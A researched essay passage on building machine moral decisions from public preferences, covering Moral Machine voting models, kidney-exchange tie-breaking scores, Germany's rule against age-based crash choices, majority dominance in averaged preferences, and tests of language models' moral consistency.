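Economists reply that nobody who allocates scarce resources can avoid such prices. Suppose a health service spends €2 million on a programme that saves ten lives and rejects another that would save 20 for the same amount. It has paid €200,000 per life in one case and refused to pay €100,000 in the other. Refusing to think about the rate did not stop the service from trading lives for money, and it led the service to save ten fewer people than it could have for the same amount.

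Baron and Leshner add that one person's absolute value can make a public decision impossible. If a single respondent says that a forest is worth an infinite amount, the average value is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another respondent says the same about health care, the averages can't guide a choice between the two. Individuals also trade even their own safety for money, for example when they risk being killed by crossing a busy street to collect a large cheque.

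This argument is persuasive about budgets, but it proves less about values. The health service's spending implies a rate even if nobody there believes that the rate measures what a life is worth. The two programmes may also differ in other important ways, such as whether the patients are already ill or whether one region has had less than its share. Baron and Leshner also note that people who act against a value may still hold it and regret what they did.

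If lives and other goods are on a par, or if "better" is vague, a range of rates may be reasonable. The health service would still need to choose one and apply it consistently, because varying the rate without a reason would save fewer lives for the same money. It could adopt €100,000 per life and publish its reasons, while admitting that €80,000 or €150,000 would have been just as defensible.

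## Should machines be built on such models?

A health service that must decide how much to spend to save a life could let a committee choose the figure or derive it from the public's answers. Some researchers propose using the public's answers for machines whose decisions raise moral questions, such as self-driving cars and the software that matches kidney donors with patients.

### Letting models vote

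Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people. It has four steps:

1. People choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. A computer fits a separate choice model to each person's answers, with weights on 23 features, such as the number of doctors and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.
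3. The computer averages everyone's weights to produce a single summary model.
4. When a car cannot avoid an accident and the law does not settle what it should do, the summary model calculates each option's utility, and the car takes the highest.

The proposal is for people's models to vote on dilemmas the people themselves have never seen. Consulting 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so a car would use the summary model instead. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common voting rules, applied to the summary model, accept the option with the highest utility as a winner, so there is no need to agree on which of these rules to use.

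Averaging people's weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two people slightly favour sparing a child over an adult, with a difference in utility of 0.2 each, while a third strongly favours the adult, with a difference of −1. A majority vote would spare the child, but the average difference is −0.2, so the summary model spares the adult. Large weights can also mean that someone answers very consistently, so the third person may have more influence without caring more than the others.

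Such conflicts seem to be rare. The summary model's choice matched a simulated vote by the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This supports using the summary model in place of a vote, but it doesn't show that the individual models describe people accurately. Each person gave only about 14 answers, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters, 20 features and five options, models fitted to 30 answers per voter gave the right winner only 75% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model as a remedy.

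### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives learned weights a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own are incompatible with them. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both. Either choice allows two transplants, and existing software breaks such ties arbitrarily.

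To find a better way, the researchers asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular, with 80 people saying it should be considered and 10 saying it should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and general health came next. The researchers gave each of these three facts two possible values, which made eight kinds of patient. Another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs, giving 8,092 comparisons, which the researchers converted into scores using a Bradley–Terry model.

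| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
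| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The probability of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. For the top two, this is 1 / 1.236, or 81%.

The matching software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score, so favouring a patient never reduces the number of transplants.

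A rule that only breaks ties can make a large difference to who gets a kidney. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of matching 20 times, and about 62% of patients found a match whether or not scores were used to break ties. Without the scores, every kind of patient had roughly the same chance, but with them, the highest-scored kind found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scored. Most of the difference was among patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

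Noothigattu and colleagues object that a score based on choice probabilities does not measure how much good a transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but the transplant is not necessarily nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues anticipated this worry and replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. Almost the same patients found a match, so the order of the scores mattered much more than the gaps between them. This defence works because the scores only break ties, and it would fail if the software had to decide whether one preferred patient should outweigh two others.

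### Why not leave it to people?

A person can't make a decision in the fraction of a second a car has, or compare all the possible combinations of swaps in a large kidney exchange. Even if a computer makes these decisions, somebody must still choose its objective. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights in existing exchanges in an ad hoc and opaque way. The realistic alternative to learned weights may therefore be weights that a few people chose without explaining why.

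Human judgement can also fail under pressure. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. A computer would apply the same weights at any hour, but if a weight were mistaken, it would apply that weight just as reliably to every patient.

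Another argument is that the people affected should have a say. Hospital committees may not share the values of the communities that pay for the hospitals. In surveys described by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, many people wanted transplant centres to consider patients' dependents and violent crimes, which most kidney exchanges ignore. But people can have a say without a model making the decision. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

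### Predicting better judgements than people make

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer, who all worked on the kidney study, have also helped develop a more ambitious proposal. It would predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial, instead of copying what they judge now. The proposal draws on ideal observer theory in philosophy, one version of which treats such a person's disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Us Be More Moral?* that the aim is to correct "mistakes that those people themselves see as mistakes".

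In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues outline how this could work for allocating kidneys. Researchers first ask the public which features are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which aren't, such as race. They then estimate weights for the relevant features from people's choices, and adjust these weights using experiments on what unbiased participants would choose. Informing people could also change the weights, since most don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, or how long someone can live on it.

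The effect of information is the easiest part to test. In the 1970s, the American judge Thurgood Marshall argued that people who knew more about the death penalty would reject it. A researcher can check this by informing some people and comparing their answers with those of others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported Marshall. Without such an experiment, a prediction about what better-informed people would say is only a guess, however accurately the model predicts the answers people give now.

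Impartiality is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a bias. Leaving race out of the patients' descriptions stops the model from using it directly, but Freedman and colleagues warn that hidden biases may remain. For example, *Computational ethics* notes that giving priority to healthier patients could disadvantage poor people, because poverty often leads to other illnesses. It is even less clear whether favouring the young is a bias. People who still favour the young after careful thought have not made a mistake by their own standards, so the method would leave that preference in place.

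### Age and the German rule

Germany has officially rejected this preference in self-driving cars. In 2016, its transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, led by a former constitutional judge. Rule 9 of BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reports that in August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the commission's rules.

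Moral Machine visitors spared the younger group about three times out of four. A car that always took the option with the highest average utility would spare the younger group every time if the groups differed only in age. The commission did agree with visitors that people should come before animals, and it accepted that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Most people would spare a child rather than a pensioner, but this does not show that a car should do so, because an "ought" does not follow from an "is". Large majorities have supported serious injustices, and a model fitted to their answers would have reproduced those injustices. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of the majority's view more precise.

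Noothigattu and colleagues can reply that they are not trying to prove what is right. Philosophers have argued about moral principles for centuries without agreeing, and a car still has to act. They suggest adding ethical and legal principles to the system over time and using the vote only where these give no answer. A car in Germany would then ignore age whatever the result of the vote. This answers the objection in the case of age, but someone other than the voters must then decide which principles can overrule them.

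The commission's members are also making moral judgements, and they could be wrong. *Computational ethics* recommends a version of reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which either a principle or a judgement about a case can be revised when the two conflict. Age is a good test, because American kidney policy already considers it to some extent. Someone who accepts both that policy and Rule 9 needs to explain why age should count for kidneys but not on the road. They might say that age matters for kidneys only because it predicts how long a transplant will help. But a child killed by a car also loses more years of life than a pensioner does, so they would need a further reason to ignore age there.

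The public's view may also be closer to the commission's than the Moral Machine suggests. When Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat young and old equally, most did, although responses to the sliders on the Moral Machine website suggested the opposite.

### Whose preferences win?

Voting is a fair way to settle disagreements only if the system treats the people who disagree fairly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, using a simplified society of two groups, with everyone in a group agreeing. A computer averages everyone's weights and uses the result to decide each case. The table applies their model to a minority of 30%, assuming everyone's weights have the same overall size and the cases vary evenly in every direction.

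| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of these disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups' views move apart. When the groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel against part of the majority's, so the result is close to the majority's view.

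People could also exaggerate. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can report weights that lean the other way by just enough to make the average match its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had no reason to exaggerate because their answers had no consequences, but they would if a carmaker announced that it would use those answers.

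These results are less damaging to averaging than they look, because in this society the minority would lose every dispute if each case were decided by majority vote. Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the computer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The minority would then win 30% of the disputes on average, and nobody would gain by exaggerating their preferences. But someone's life might depend on the views of one very unusual person.

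*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps the models separate and combines their choices with voting rules designed to share influence proportionally over a series of decisions. It tests these rules on Moral Machine data, with each country's model as a voter. This answers the objection that averages hide disagreement, but it weakens the argument from consistency. If a rule gives each group a share of the wins over time, two identical accidents may end differently because it is a different group's turn. That would be hard to explain to a victim's family, though it may be acceptable for sharing out food donations.

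### From imagined cases to real ones

Participants in the Moral Machine know for certain who will die. A real car must act on uncertain estimates of who is in front of it and how badly a collision would hurt them. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. The German commission goes further and holds that nobody can standardise a choice between one human life and another in advance, because it depends on the actual situation. But a car still needs a program, and if the code doesn't address that choice, some other part of the code will determine the result.

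Visitors may also have known little about the dilemmas or answered carelessly. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average, but averaging cancels only random errors, not those that most people share. How a question is framed can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction, as it did when students compared medical treatments.

A better reply is to ask informed people about decisions that somebody has to make. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This suggests that a model can learn from the answers of people who know the problem, although predicting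 their answers to a questionnaire is not the same as predicting what they would decide about a real delivery.

Kidney allocation lies in between. The survey question, which of two patients should get the kidney, closely resembles the real decision. But Freedman and colleagues' participants were members of the public who had no expert advice on, for example, the prospects of someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and would first involve patients, donors, doctors and policymakers. Their survey also did not offer a lottery, which many people in McElfresh and colleagues' experiments preferred to choosing between similar patients. To follow the public's judgement, an exchange would need to know whether people want it to break ties by score.

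### Language models and the human average

Researchers now compare language models with the same kind of human data, although developers did not necessarily train these models to reproduce it. Larger models come closer to the average Moral Machine effects, but Takemoto's fitted trend implies that a model must be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation in this distance between models.

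Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, especially if they were small. The fitted equation implies that reasoning reduces the distance from those averages by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and by about 9% for one with 100 billion.

Takemoto calls closeness to the human averages "alignment", but notes that these averages mostly reflect Western participants and are not a universal moral standard. The German rule shows why this matters. Suppose a model matched people on every other factor but ignored age, gender and fitness, as Rule 9 requires. The human effects for these three are about 0.49, 0.1 and 0.2, so its distance from the human averages would be

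√(0.49² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54

A model that discriminated exactly as much as the average visitor would have a distance of zero and count as better aligned.

A small distance also does not show how a model reaches its answers. Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that a model that weighs moral values should at least be able to rank them. Between January and April 2026, they gave five language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The descriptions covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not physically hurting people. Each model received six sets of 21 pairs, each in two orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices across the five models.

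In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles matched the model's preference in every pair. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce choices that fit a single ranking in only about one in 400 sets. But the model's preferences were often weak. There were only eight sets in which it gave the higher-ranked option at least 90% probability in every pair.

Reversing the order of the descriptions also changed the ranking or the pattern of contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons. These changes are stronger evidence against competence than the failure to produce a ranking, because the order in which two wrongs appear on a page is morally irrelevant. Someone who compares kidney patients by counting points in their favour can also end up with circular preferences, while still responding to morally relevant facts.

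When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, most of the disorder disappeared, and four of the five models had a consistent ranking. Physical harm was at the top and loyalty at or near the bottom, much like most people's rankings. But averaging can create a ranking that was not there before, as in this invented example with three wrongs, A, B and C.

| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
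|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B worse than C | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C worse than A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| **Ranking, worst first** | None (a circle) | B, A, C | A, B, C |

The average ranking matches neither set. Wasson and colleagues also found that the average rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok appeared in none of the models' individual sets. Averaging over the two orders is still a reasonable way to remove a bias towards the first option, so the average may reflect a real tendency. But a user asks a question once, in one order, and the average may not predict the answer.

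All five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them look less consistent than they can be. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models with and without reasoning. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time without reasoning and 59% with it. Its smallest version improved from 25% to 58%, so reasoning helped more than size did. The test is strict, because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. Developers have also released more capable models since then.

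Agreement with human averages can show that a language model has learned which options people tend to favour. That is useful for predicting how the public will react to a policy. Testing for competence requires changing the dilemmas. A competent model should change its answer when a morally relevant fact changes, such as whether a patient consented, but not when only the wording or order changes.
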